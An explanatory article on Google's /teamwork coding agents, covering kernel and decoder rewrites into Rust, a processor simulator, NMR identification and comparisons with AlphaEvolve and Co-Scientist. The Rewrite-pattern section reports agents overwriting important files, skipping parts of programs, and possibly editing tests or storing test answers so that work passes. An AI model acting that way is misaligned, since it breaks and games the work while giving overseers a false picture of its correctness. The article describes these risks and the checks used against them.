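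*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that a mathematical paper traditionally recorded how someone came to know something. Readers of an AI-generated paper can no longer assume that anyone went through that process, even if every step is correct. The essay also acknowledges that a proof's origin need not affect what a reader can gain from it. The three mathematicians who wrote the Hadwiger paper did work through the AI's argument and can now explain it to others. There may be nobody who can do the same for the thousands of small steps in a computer-checked proof like the one for Courtade–Kumar.

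## What have the agents rewritten, sped up and repaired in software?

In Google's two largest software projects with /teamwork, agents using Gemini 4 Argon translated code from the programming language C++ into Rust. They rewrote most of Zircon, the core of an operating system, and the video decoder libgav1. Agents running on earlier models had already built a processor simulator, sped up two open-source libraries and written the small operating system that Google showed in May.

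### Why translate code that already works?

C++ lets a program write to memory it shouldn't. If a program reserves space for 100 numbers, a user sends 120, and the program doesn't check the length, it writes the last 20 over whatever comes next in memory. An attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the computer. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, rejects code that contains many of these memory errors. Others, such as writing past the end of a list, are normally caught while the program is running, and it stops before they do damage.

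Zircon is the kernel of Google's operating system Fuchsia. A kernel controls memory and hardware for all other programs, so an error in it can expose the whole machine. Video decoders are also attractive targets for attackers because they process files that often come from strangers.

Dariusz Hałas (2026), in iMagazine's *Gemini 4 Argon*, cites the software industry's usual estimate that memory errors in C and C++ cause about 70% of critical vulnerabilities. Rewriting the code by hand has been too expensive for most companies. Hałas also warns that a memory-safe program can still be incorrect. The faulty calculator in the village hall example would still compile in Rust, because storing the wrong time is a logic error.

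Rust also lets programmers lift some of the restrictions by marking code as `unsafe`. A kernel needs some unsafe code to control hardware directly. But agents could translate C++ almost line by line into unsafe Rust, which might pass the same tests and add little security. The share of unsafe code would be a useful measure of both rewrites, but KIberblick's account of the November results does not include it.

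### How the Rewrite pattern works

Most programs consist of modules that use one another. Imagine a small program with three modules:

- *storage* reserves memory
- *list* uses that memory to keep a list of names
- *search* looks for a name in the list.

In the Rewrite pattern, agents can start on a module only once its dependencies compile, so they would translate *storage* first, then *list*, then *search*.

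An agent that translated *search* first would have no list to look through. It could write a placeholder that always returns an empty list, and *search* would compile and correctly report that it had found nothing. If nobody replaced the placeholder, the finished program would never find a name. Translating in order removes the need for such placeholders.

The other main rule is that the translation must pass the original program's tests, and agents may not edit those tests to hide a wrong answer. The original tests are better than new ones written by the agent that translated the code, because that agent might misunderstand a module and repeat the mistake in both the code and the tests.

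These rules don't prevent every problem. A module can compile and still be wrong, and agents may build other modules on it before a test reveals the error. The Auditor still has to look for test answers stored in the program.

Google Cloud found similar problems in a separate project to translate the code of large AI models. Agents working alone overwrote important files or skipped parts of the program. The team's solution also began with mapping the dependencies. An agent called the Planner did this with conventional analysis software, which is more reliable than having a language model work them out from the code.

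### Zircon: 800,000 lines in two weeks

According to KIberblick, the agents translated the remaining C++ in the Zircon kernel into about 800,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. About a quarter of the kernel was already in Rust when they started. The translated kernel passes all of its unit tests and boots on ARM processors, the type used in most phones.

The two checks complement each other. A unit test examines one small piece of a program, such as the function that reserves memory. Booting tests whether many pieces work together on a real machine, but only in one typical situation. A kernel could pass both checks and still fail when two processor cores change the same data at almost the same moment, which might happen once in a million runs.

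Neither check measures speed, and KIberblick reports no speed comparison of the old and new kernels. Speed matters because a slower kernel slows down every program on the device.

The two weeks also exclude the checks planned before production use. Hałas reports that Google said in September the kernel code would first go through automated audits, human review and tests on emulated hardware. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to read 800,000 lines. Review could therefore take far longer than the translation unless many people share the work or reviewers read only the riskiest parts.

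Accounts of the project's size differ. KIberblick reports 800,000 lines of new Rust, while Hałas reports more than 800,000 lines of old C and C++. For libgav1, KIberblick reports 170,000 lines of Rust and Leiphone reports 170,000 lines of C++. The old and new versions could be similar in length, but more likely someone mixed them up.

### libgav1: from four times slower to faster than the original

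libgav1 turns compressed video in the AV1 format back into pictures. The agents' Rust version matches the original bit for bit, so the two decoders produce exactly the same pixels from the same video.

This is a stronger check than an ordinary test suite because the original decoder supplies the expected output for any video. Agents can compare the two versions on thousands of videos without anyone writing a test for each. The comparison should also include damaged and malicious files, which a decoder has to reject safely.

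The first Rust version was correct but four times slower than the original. The final version was 20 to 30% faster than the original. If the original takes 60 seconds to decode a film clip, the first version would take about 240 seconds and the final one 46 to 50.

#### What changed between the two versions

KIberblick reports that the agents made the decoder faster after they received profiling tools and a speed target. A profiler measures how long each part of a program takes, so the agents could see which parts were worth improving. The target gave them a reason to improve speed, because until then a slow decoder met the conditions as long as its pictures were right.

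Google's engineers presumably noticed the problem and supplied the tools and the target. If so, this is an example of how "collaboration with human experts" can work in a software project, with people deciding that speed matters and finding a way to measure it, and agents writing the faster code.

Much of a decoder's speed comes from SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. For example, a decoder often averages two pictures. A high-definition picture has 2,073,600 brightness values, so a processor that averages 16 pairs at a time needs 129,600 averaging instructions instead of about two million.

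Agents rewrote 32,000 lines of SIMD code in libgav1, according to *Gemini 4震撼发布，已实现RSI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网). They repeatedly compiled the code and studied the compiler's output, which shows whether the compiler has used fast instructions. This is often hard to tell from the source code.

#### Two sets of speed figures

Google's September 30 announcement, as covered by 凤凰网, gave different figures from the November account. According to the announcement, the new code was 2.7 times faster than an earlier Rust version and about as fast as the C++ original, so the earlier version must have taken about 2.7 times as long as the original. The slow version in the November account took four times as long.

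The agents may have kept working after September, which would explain how the decoder went from matching the original to beating it. The different starting points are harder to explain, but Google may have used other videos or another processor, or the two accounts may refer to different early versions. Hałas says people wrote the earlier Rust version, while KIberblick presents the slow version as the first stage of the agents' rewrite.

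The final result does not show that Rust is faster than C++, because the agents put a lot of effort into speeding up the Rust version and might have achieved a similar gain by improving the C++ original. The original was still hard to beat, because the comparison included its hand-written low-level code, according to Leiphone.

### A simulated processor

In August, Google reported that agents using Gemini 3.7 Flash had built a simulator of a RISC-V processor from scratch. RISC-V is an open standard that defines the instructions a processor can execute. A simulator is a program that imitates the processor, so engineers can test software or a new design without making a chip.

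The agents' simulator imitates an out-of-order processor, which does not always carry out instructions in the order the programmer wrote them. Suppose a program has three instructions:

1. Fetch a price from memory.
2. Add 10 to the price.
3. Multiply two numbers that are already in the processor.

The second instruction has to wait for the first, which may take 100 cycles, or ticks of the processor's clock. An out-of-order processor does the multiplication in the meantime. A cycle-accurate simulator has to calculate the right results and reproduce how many cycles everything takes.

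Google reported one check for each requirement. The simulator boots xv6, a small teaching operating system, to a command prompt, which shows that it calculates well enough to run a substantial program. Its cycle counts differ from those of real hardware by 0.71%.

Booting an operating system is an established check in chip design. *CHIA*, a library for designing chips with AI, also used it after language models added features to BOOM, an out-of-order RISC-V processor.

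The cycle figure is harder to interpret. Errors can cancel out in a total, so a simulator that counts too many cycles for fetching data and too few for multiplication could get the total nearly right but be inaccurate for a program that mostly multiplies. Google's August post does not name the programs used to get the 0.71% figure. If the agents adjusted the simulator until it matched those programs, the error on new ones could be much larger.

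### Faster open-source libraries

In its August post, Google also reported changes to two C++ libraries, Eigen and ParlayHash. Eigen does matrix and vector calculations. ParlayHash lets many processor cores use the same hash table at once, a hash table being a structure for finding stored items quickly.

For Eigen, the agents wrote SIMD "fast-paths", quicker routines for particular cases. For ParlayHash, they doubled the rate at which a program can insert items into a table and reduced memory use by 25%.

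Google said that the changes had "landed upstream", meaning that they are now in the official versions of the libraries. This is useful evidence of quality, because a project's developers have to maintain any code they accept. They usually care whether it is readable and works on many kinds of computer, which a speed test does not measure.

iMagazine's *Google prezentuje model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists further software projects with Gemini 4 Argon, but does not attribute them to /teamwork.

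| Project | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Chromium, the basis of the Chrome browser | Separated the basic handling of web pages from a folder of about 6 million lines |
| Python ADK, Google's toolkit for building agents | Sessions in memory take 40% less time to prepare, and modules load 21% faster |
| xTB, a program for modeling molecules | Predicts three-dimensional structures 2.3 times faster |

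The Chromium project took several weeks and affected hundreds of files. It lets users move tabs between windows and side panels without reloading the page. Reorganizing an old program this way takes a different skill from translating it, because the agents have to change its structure without breaking anything that relies on it.

Agents also searched for wasted memory across Google's computers. They analyzed measurements from running programs and proposed changes that freed more than 300 tebibytes, 凤凰网 reports. That is roughly the memory of 19,000 laptops with 16 gibibytes each. Google expected the total to reach at least 500 tebibytes. The article describes a team of Argon agents but does not say that they used /teamwork.

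### The operating system from May

The agents in the May demonstration used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write a kernel, a file system, and drivers for the screen and keyboard from scratch. The run lasted about 12 hours and cost $917, according to MCP Directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026). Together, the 93 agents called the model about once every three seconds on average, at about six cents per call.

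Running Doom tests several parts of an operating system together, because the game has to read files, reserve memory, respond to keys and draw on the screen. But Doom is only one program, and Google's Antigravity team acknowledged that the system had no sandboxing, which keeps a faulty or malicious program from interfering with others, and no support for complex multithreading, in which a program does several things at once.

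The team also had agents build a photo editor, a messaging app and a platform where several users could work together. It described all three as functional starting points that did not match the scale or security of commercial products.

Rabanser and colleagues pointed out that Google had not released the operating system's code, the long prompt or the logs, so outsiders could not tell how good the code was or whether agents had copied parts of it from the internet. Google had not reported comparing the code with existing operating systems, which might have shown whether any was copied. It also did not say how many attempts had failed, or whether anyone had to restart the final run or approve steps in it.

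They still considered the project further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck, and they praised Google for publishing the cost.

The later rewrites give better evidence of correctness, because agents had to match an existing program. But the original developers of Zircon and libgav1 had already made most of the difficult design decisions.

### Have the agents found and fixed bugs?

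A convincing bug report contains an input that makes the program fail. In the village hall example, that input was the long booking with a shorter one inside it. After a successful repair, the program handles the input correctly and still passes its earlier tests.

There is little public evidence that /teamwork can fix bugs in existing software. Google's August post lists speed improvements but no bug fixes, and KIberblick mentions none among the November results. The agents must fix their own mistakes during a run to get 800,000 lines of code to pass a test suite. Repairing a program that has been in use for years is a different task, because the easy bugs have usually been fixed already.

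The clearest reported discovery is a critical flaw in medical software that hospitals in several parts of the world use. The security company Wiz found it using Gemini 4 Argon, and earlier leading models had missed it, 凤凰网 reports. The article does not say how Wiz confirmed the flaw or whether anyone has fixed it. Wiz may have withheld these details because publishing them before hospitals had updated their software would have helped attackers. Nothing indicates that this was a /teamwork run.

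Argon tied for first place on CWE-bench, a test of how well models repair vulnerabilities, with a score of 68%, according to 凤凰网. The test measures the model rather than a team of agents. iMagazine reports that with Argon in Antigravity, Google had to undo almost a third fewer of the agents' changes. Engineers often undo a change because it broke something, so this suggests that the agents introduced fewer bugs.

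A translation can also preserve old bugs. If the original libgav1 drew one pixel in the wrong color, a Rust version that matched it bit for bit would do the same, and an agent that corrected the color would fail the comparison. But Rust's compiler may force the agents to deal with memory errors, so they may have uncovered old ones in Zircon and libgav1. A list of these errors would be valuable, and engineers could confirm each one by making the original program fail.

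### What outsiders can inspect

Many of these projects are open source, so anyone can read and run their code, but finding out which parts the agents wrote is much harder.

| Project | Open to outsiders | Apparently available only to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen and ParlayHash | The code and its history | A list of the agents' changes |
| Zircon | The kernel's public repository | Records of the rewrite and the test on ARM hardware |
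| libgav1 | The original decoder | The videos and computers behind the speed figures |
| RISC-V simulator | The reported error of 0.71% | The programs behind that figure |
| Operating system | A short video and the cost | The code, the full prompt and the logs |
| Memory savings | Nothing beyond the totals | The measurements and the changes |

Some of the preparation for the Zircon rewrite is public. In May, Adam Barth submitted core libraries for running Rust code in the kernel (*Add zr and kalloc*, 2026), so the agents did not have to work out from scratch how Rust and Zircon fit together. Barth's change came months before Google announced the rewrite, and it does not show that the agents' 800,000 lines are now part of the official kernel.

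Eigen's public history is more detailed, but it does not establish who did what. One change, which adds fast paths for multiplying a matrix by a vector, resembles Google's description. Its message lists Rasmus Munk Larsen as a co-author and does not mention Google's agents. A more recent change, listed under Michael Tesch's name, speeds up the same kind of multiplication on ARM processors.

The same history includes a change by an account named "eigen-review-bot", but nothing links that account to /teamwork. Anyone can measure how much faster these changes make Eigen, but an outsider can't credit the agents with a particular change unless Google publishes its merge request number, the label under which the project's maintainers discussed and accepted it.

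## What have the agents done in chemistry and machine-learning engineering?

In chemistry, a team of 30 agents identified molecules from their nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectra, and its first answer was exactly right in 95% of cases, Leiphone reports. In machine-learning engineering, agents worked on graphs with a trillion edges and on code for Google's own AI chips.

Google did not list any of this work in August, so the results are probably from the fall. They are harder to assess than the proofs and the software because Google does not appear to have released a paper or code for any of them.

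### How a spectrum points to a molecule

A chemist who has made or isolated a substance needs to know its structure, meaning which atoms its molecules contain and how they are connected. The standard method is NMR, which involves putting a sample in a strong magnetic field and measuring the radio frequencies at which the atomic nuclei respond. These frequencies depend slightly on what surrounds each nucleus.

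A spectrum of the hydrogen nuclei contains three kinds of clues:

- The position of a peak, called its chemical shift and measured in parts per million (ppm), depends on the atoms nearby. Hydrogens close to an oxygen atom usually appear at higher values.
- The size of a peak is proportional to the number of hydrogens that produce it.
- Hydrogens on a neighboring carbon split a peak into several lines. In simple cases, *n* neighbors give *n* + 1 lines.

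Suppose a chemist knows that an unknown molecule has four carbon, eight hydrogen and two oxygen atoms, and that its spectrum has three peaks. Many molecules have this formula, but the number of peaks rules out some of them, such as butanoic acid, which would give four peaks, and 1,4-dioxane, which would give one.

Two of the remaining candidates are harder to tell apart:

- ethyl acetate, a common nail polish remover: CH₃–CO–O–CH₂–CH₃
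- methyl propanoate: CH₃–O–CO–CH₂–CH₃

Ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate each have a CH₃ group with no hydrogens on the neighboring atom, and a CH₂ group next to another CH₃ group. Both spectra therefore contain one unsplit peak, one peak with four lines and one with three, and corresponding peaks are the same size. Only the peaks' positions differ, because an oxygen atom is next to the CH₂ group in ethyl acetate and next to the isolated CH₃ group in methyl propanoate.

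A simulator can settle the question by predicting where each candidate's peaks should be. The values below are typical values in ppm, and the predictions are rounded.

| Spectrum | CH₃ with three lines | CH₃ with one line | CH₂ with four lines | Total difference from the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.26 | 2.05 | 4.12 | |
| Predicted for methyl propanoate | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 3.63 |
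| Predicted for ethyl acetate | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.11 |

The simulator rules out methyl propanoate by a wide margin. Larger molecules are harder to identify because there are far more candidates, and some differ only in where a branch joins a long chain of carbon atoms. If that difference moves the peaks by less than the simulator's usual error, its predictions can't show which candidate is right.

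### Why an accurate simulator is hard to build

Chemists usually accept a proposed structure when its predicted spectrum matches the measured one, as *Neural Quantum States for Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy* (2026) explains. To predict a spectrum, a quantum-chemistry program first calculates the chemical shifts and the couplings (how strongly nuclei affect one another). A second calculation turns these numbers into a spectrum.

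The computation needed for the second step grows quickly with the number of hydrogens. A hydrogen nucleus has two possible states in a magnetic field, so each additional hydrogen doubles the number of combined states. Five coupled hydrogens have 32 combined states, and the 14 that the paper simulates for sucrose (table sugar) have 16,384.

Simulators can save time by leaving out complex correlations between nuclei that should hardly affect the result. According to the paper, these shortcuts need checking for each arrangement of couplings. A team of agents may test hundreds of candidates, so it needs a fast simulator. But if a shortcut distorts the spectrum of the correct molecule, the agents may reject that molecule and settle on a wrong one that happens to fit better.

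### What the 95% could mean

Leiphone, which describes the chemistry result in a single sentence, reports that the agents worked on complex NMR spectra together with a "physically constrained" simulator and reached 95% on "top-1 exact match". That score counts an answer as correct only if the molecule ranked first exactly matches the correct one.

The agents probably proposed structures, predicted their spectra with the simulator, and revised or ruled out candidates whose spectra didn't match. The sentence omits how 30 agents divided this work, which Gemini model they used, and which molecules they had to identify.

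Testing the agents on more molecules gives a more precise estimate of their success rate. If they identified 19 out of 20, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. If they identified 950 out of 1,000, the range would be about 93% to 96%.

The difficulty of the task also depends on what the agents received besides the spectra. *Atomic Diffusion Models for Small Molecule Structure Elucidation from NMR Spectra* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is given the chemical formula along with one-dimensional spectra like the one in the example. A formula excludes the vast majority of molecules before the search begins. Two-dimensional spectra also help, by showing which atoms are connected or close together. A list of possible answers would make the task easier still, because the agents would only have to choose the best match.

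Finally, a scoring rule has to specify whether the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms counts. Some pairs of molecules have the same atoms and bonds but are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, and their ordinary NMR spectra look the same.

Scores can depend heavily on whether a molecule's three-dimensional arrangement has to be correct. *A large-scale foundation model enables simulation-to-real adaptation* (2026) tested a model called UltraNMR on finding the right molecule in a library. UltraNMR ranked the right molecule first in 43.2% of cases when the scoring ignored the arrangement, but in only 15.5% when the arrangement had to be correct.

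### How other systems compare

The most useful comparison is with the single agent in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem* (2026). Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues gave a language model spectrum-processing tools, tables of known chemical shifts, checks for its answers and instructions based on how a chemist reasons, but did not train it on spectra. They tested the agent on three datasets and compared it with graduate students on one.

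| Solver | Test | Right molecule ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Google's team of 30 agents | Not reported | 95% |
| Single agent | van Bramer dataset | 80% |
| Single agent | Alberts dataset | 71% |
| Graduate students | Alberts dataset | 66% |
| UltraNMR | Library search on the NMRGym benchmark, ignoring three-dimensional arrangement | 43.2% |
| Single agent | AstraZeneca dataset | 20% |

The same agent scored from 20% to 80% depending on the dataset. If Google's molecules were as hard as those in the AstraZeneca dataset, 95% would be a very large advance. If they were more like the van Bramer molecules, 95% would still be a clear improvement, but a newer model alone might explain it.

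Checking candidates with predicted spectra predates November. *Multi-Agent Closed-Loop Reasoning for Organic Structure Elucidation from Multimodal Spectra* (2026), a paper from August, describes agents that draft structures, predict the spectra of each, score the match and refine their drafts. The agents combine several types of spectra, which helps when two candidates look alike in one type but not in another.

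Other researchers have built specialized models instead of using general-purpose agents. Xiong and colleagues' system predicts a molecule's structure directly from its spectra and formula. *Inverse-IMPRESSION* (Jin, 2026) presents a platform that treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as links. Such models can answer quickly once trained. A team of agents is likely to be slower and more expensive, but it can keep testing alternatives when the first answer doesn't fit.

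Chemists would also want a comparison with the software they already use. *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation* (Kamber, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with ChemDraw and MestReNova, two standard commercial programs. Anthropic claimed only that Claude is starting to help chemists in their daily work, and called that claim "modest". It also pointed out that a language model can show its reasoning step by step, so a chemist can check it. A /teamwork run should have the same advantage if its files record why the agents rejected each alternative.

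### Could the agents have known the answers?

Chemists have published spectra for many molecules. If Google's test used some of these, the model may have seen the solutions in training, or the agents may have found them online unless Google blocked web searches. Unpublished spectra of newly made molecules would avoid both problems.

Simulated test spectra would create a different problem if the same simulator also checked the agents' candidates. The correct molecule would always match perfectly, because the simulator would make the same errors both times. Real spectra also contain noise, impurities and overlapping peaks, so a team that scored 95% on simulated spectra could do much worse on spectra measured in a laboratory.

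Google could resolve most of these doubts without releasing the agents' code. If it published a list of the test molecules, with the spectra and the agents' answers, other groups could run their own systems on the same test.

Chemists can already use a related Google tool. *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* (Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of add-ons that Google DeepMind introduced on November 25. They interpret another kind of measurement, tandem mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules apart and weighs the fragments. The add-ons combine Gemini's knowledge of chemistry with established programs for analyzing the spectra. They are separate from the NMR project, so their release does not allow anyone to check the 95% figure.

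### Graphs with a trillion edges

A graph in this sense is a set of items, called nodes, with links between them, called edges. The nodes could be web pages and the edges the links from one page to another. Companies use graphs to find groups of similar items, recommend products and detect fraud.

In its November announcement, Google Research refers readers to an Antigravity blog post about Gemini 4 Argon, trillion-edge graphs and TPU kernels, so Argon was presumably the model used for both the graph and kernel projects. Press coverage does not appear to give a baseline, the size of the improvement or how it was measured for either project.

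The graph's size alone makes the project a serious engineering problem. An edge can be stored as the ID numbers of the two nodes it connects. At eight bytes per number, a trillion edges take 16 terabytes, as much as the combined memory of 1,000 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. A computer that handled a million edges per second would need more than 11 days to go through them once, and many graph algorithms do so repeatedly.

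Dividing the work among 1,000 computers could reduce this to about 17 minutes if they never had to wait for one another. But if a program assigns the nodes to computers at random, 99.9% of the edges will connect nodes on different computers, so the computers may spend most of their time exchanging messages. A better program keeps closely connected nodes on the same computer, but finding such groups is itself a large graph problem.

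Agents could therefore have improved many things, including the algorithm, how the program divides the graph, the number of messages or the memory it uses. Each improvement would need a different measurement. A tenfold gain over a simple first version would be much less significant than a 20% gain over a program that Google's engineers had optimized for years.

It is also hard to check that such a program is correct at full size, because there may be no other program that can process the whole graph. Engineers can compare its answers with those of a slow, reliable program on small graphs, but some errors appear only on large ones. For example, a program that labels nodes with 32-bit numbers can distinguish only about 4.3 billion of them, so it would fail on a larger graph even if it passed every small test.

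### Code for Google's TPU chips

TPUs (tensor processing units) are chips that Google designed for machine learning. A TPU kernel is a small program that performs one calculation on such a chip. It is unrelated to an operating-system kernel like Zircon. AI models run the same kernels repeatedly, so a small speedup can save a lot of computing time.

Part of the gain usually comes from moving less data. Suppose a model must double a million numbers and then add 1 to each. With two separate kernels, the chip reads the numbers, writes the doubled ones to memory, reads them back and writes the final results, for four million transfers in total. A single kernel that does both steps, called a fused kernel, needs only two million.

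#### How to measure a faster kernel

*JAXBench* (2026) is a public test for this kind of work, with 50 calculations for TPUs that are large enough to keep the chip busy. It compiles each kernel that an AI system writes, checks its results and measures its speed on a real chip. The AI system can use this feedback to revise the kernel. For eight of the calculations, the benchmark also includes kernels that experts tuned by hand.

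Google's compiler, XLA, automatically translates a model's calculations into code for the chip. Writing faster code than XLA's is useful, but a specialist might easily have done the same, so beating one of these expert-optimized kernels is better evidence of skill.

#### MaxKernel, a similar system with published results

Google has published figures for MaxKernel, another team of agents that writes TPU kernels and is separate from /teamwork. Its agents plan a kernel, write it, correct errors, test it and time it, according to *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026). A developer can guide the agents at key points or let them work alone. In a third mode, the agents explore many more designs, which takes longer but can find solutions that step-by-step improvement would miss.

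| Test | Comparison | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50 calculations in JAXBench | Code optimized by the XLA compiler | 1.58 times |
| Eight kernels in production use | Code written by specialists | 2.32 times |

Both averages are geometric means, which multiply the speedups instead of adding them. If one kernel becomes four times faster and another stays the same, the geometric mean is 2.

The gains vary widely. *MaxKernel* (2026) includes tests on kernels from recent open models, including one for a memory-saving calculation in DeepSeek's models. Voss reports that MaxKernel cut this kernel's running time from 3.12 to 2.856 milliseconds, making it about 9% faster. If it is one of the eight production kernels, the other seven must have become about 2.6 times faster on average. Some of the specialists' code probably left a lot of room for improvement.

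Voss argues that MaxKernel's performance should carry over to new problems because the agents do not use a library of human-written kernels. This argument is only partly convincing, since their language model may have been trained on many such kernels. The paper acknowledges that expert guidance still helps with some very complex kernels, where the agents can get stuck on a design that no small change improves.

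MaxKernel and earlier work on chips and kernels by AlphaEvolve, another Google system, make it plausible that a /teamwork run could produce faster TPU code. But MaxKernel's figures can't replace the missing figures for /teamwork, because MaxKernel has different agents and tools and was built specifically for this task. Its code is public, so anyone with access to a TPU can test it on their own kernels.

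## How does /teamwork differ from AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist?

AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist are AI systems for research that Google built before /teamwork. AlphaEvolve repeatedly changes a computer program to raise its score on a numerical test, while Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to investigate. /teamwork takes on a whole project, such as a proof or a large program, and works until the result passes the agreed checks.

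All three systems alternate between proposing and criticizing. *AI-Driven Research in EconCS Tutorial* (Dütting and Paes Leme, 2026) calls this an actor-critic loop, in which the actor proposes a solution, the critic gives feedback, and the actor tries again. The tutorial recommends the loop especially when the critic is more structured than another language model, and its examples include Lean and AlphaEvolve's scoring function. The most important difference between the three systems is their choice of critic.

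### AlphaEvolve breeds programs

AlphaEvolve dates from May 14, 2025, when Google's AI laboratory announced it in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It keeps a population of programs, each of which is a possible solution to the same problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection:

1. The system picks some of the better programs from the population.
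2. A language model changes them to create new programs.
3. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best of the correct programs join the population, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a courier wants to fit parcels into as few vans as possible. Each van holds 10 units, and the parcels have sizes 3, 3, 7 and 7. The first program takes the parcels in that order and puts each into the first van with enough room. Both small parcels go into one van and each large one needs its own, so the program uses three vans. The model changes the program to load the largest parcels first, so that a small parcel fits next to each large one. The new program uses two vans and joins the population.

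Another change might reduce the number to one van by leaving parcels behind. The evaluator must check that every parcel is in a van so that it rejects that program. It should also test each program on many lists of parcels, because a rule that works well on this list may do badly on others.

AlphaEvolve keeps some variety among its programs. If it always started from the best one, it could get stuck, since reaching a much better program may require first trying a worse one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two methods for keeping this variety. One divides the population into "islands" that evolve partly separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps good programs of different kinds, such as short ones and long ones.

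#### Writing the evaluator is the hard part

The user supplies a description of the problem, the evaluator and a first program, which can be simple. The user also marks which parts of the program AlphaEvolve may change, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026).

The evaluator has to turn what the user wants into a number. The online shop Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its 28-day demand forecasts. A forecast that is right on average could still leave the shop short of stock next week, so Coolblue's score combined the first seven days with the full 28 and heavily penalized forecasts that were too low. After 200 iterations, the forecasting error was more than 5% lower.

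Users rarely get the evaluator right on the first attempt. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring to guide the system toward valid solutions. AlphaEvolve can run without help once it has an evaluator, but much of the human work goes into deciding what the evaluator should reward.

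#### Results so far

AlphaEvolve's best-known early results concern Google's own computers. InfoQ (2025) reports that by the end of 2025, AlphaEvolve had found a job-scheduling method that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It had also cut the running time of one component used in training Gemini by 23%. This reduced total training time by only about 1%, which suggests the component accounted for about 4% of the total.

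A more recent result is an improved version of DeepConsensus, a Google model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve*, an overview published in May 2026, reports that the new version led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. The sequencing company PacBio is using the improved model to analyze genetic data more accurately and at lower cost.

AlphaEvolve works best when a solution is hard to find but easy to score. The overview gives electricity grids as an example. A plan for a grid has to meet demand without overloading any line, and a computer can quickly check whether it does. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that proposes such plans, raising the share of cases in which the network found a workable plan from 14% to over 88%.

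Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 9, 2026. Its evaluator runs on the customer's own machines, so Oak Ridge National Laboratory could test candidate programs on its Frontier supercomputer.

### Co-Scientist holds a tournament of ideas

Google first described Co-Scientist in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* in February 2025 and published the research in *Nature* on May 19, 2026. Co-Scientist is unrelated to Coscientist, an earlier system for chemistry.

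A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding an existing drug that might treat a certain disease. A supervisor agent then divides the work among six others. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes their jobs:

| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Generation | Proposes hypotheses based on the literature and data |
| Proximity | Groups similar hypotheses, so that the search covers a wide range |
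| Reflection | Reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty |
| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in pairs, partly through simulated debates |
| Evolution | Refines and combines the highest-ranked hypotheses |
| Meta-review | Draws lessons from the debates and writes the final proposal |

The ranking uses Elo ratings, a method best known from chess. Every hypothesis starts with the same rating, gains points when it wins a comparison, and loses points when it loses one. Beating a higher-rated hypothesis earns more points. The system prioritizes new hypotheses and pairs with similar ratings, probably because these comparisons are the most informative. When the hypotheses stop improving, the Evolution agent creates new ones from the best so far.

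A hypothesis with a high rating tends to win these comparisons, but that does not make it likely to be true, because a language model judges them and nobody has run the experiment yet.

The system checks claims against existing evidence. Google DeepMind reports that most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses, using web searches and databases such as ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) and UniProt (proteins). These checks can expose a hypothesis that contradicts published work. They are less helpful for catching a new idea that is wrong but fits everything known so far.

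#### From a proposal to the laboratory

In one of its leading tests, Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and combinations of drugs that might reinforce one another. Researchers then tested candidates *in vitro* (outside the body), according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026).

Google DeepMind did not say in its May announcement how many candidates the researchers tested or how many worked, so the announcement gives no success rate to compare with AlphaEvolve's figures. *The Calibration Turn* warns against treating an idea that is ready to test experimentally as a broader discovery. For example, a drug that kills leukemia cells in a dish may be too toxic for patients or break down before it reaches the cancer.

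Individual researchers can apply to use Co-Scientist through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation. In May, organizations including the drug company Daiichi Sankyo and the US national laboratories were testing a version for businesses.

### The three systems side by side

| | AlphaEvolve | Co-Scientist | /teamwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user supplies | A problem description, a first program and an evaluator | A research goal | A task and conditions for accepting the result |
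| The agents produce | A program with a better score | Ranked hypotheses and a research proposal | A finished piece of work, such as a proof or a translated program |
| What rejects a bad candidate | The evaluator | Other agents, then laboratory experiments | Other agents and automatic checks, sometimes human experts |
| Length of a run | From 200 iterations to nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks, in customers' projects | Varies, with up to thousands of research directions | Hours or days, and two weeks for the Zircon kernel |
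| Where people take part | Writing and revising the evaluator, then reviewing the program | Setting the goal, choosing among hypotheses and testing them | Agreeing on the task, sometimes guiding the work, and reviewing the result |

The longest AlphaEvolve run in the table is from the payment company Klarna, which used it to speed up the training of a machine-learning model. The run's nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks work out to about one every five minutes. The length of a run depends heavily on how long the evaluator takes. Scoring a program that packs parcels can take a second, while testing a change to a large model may take hours.

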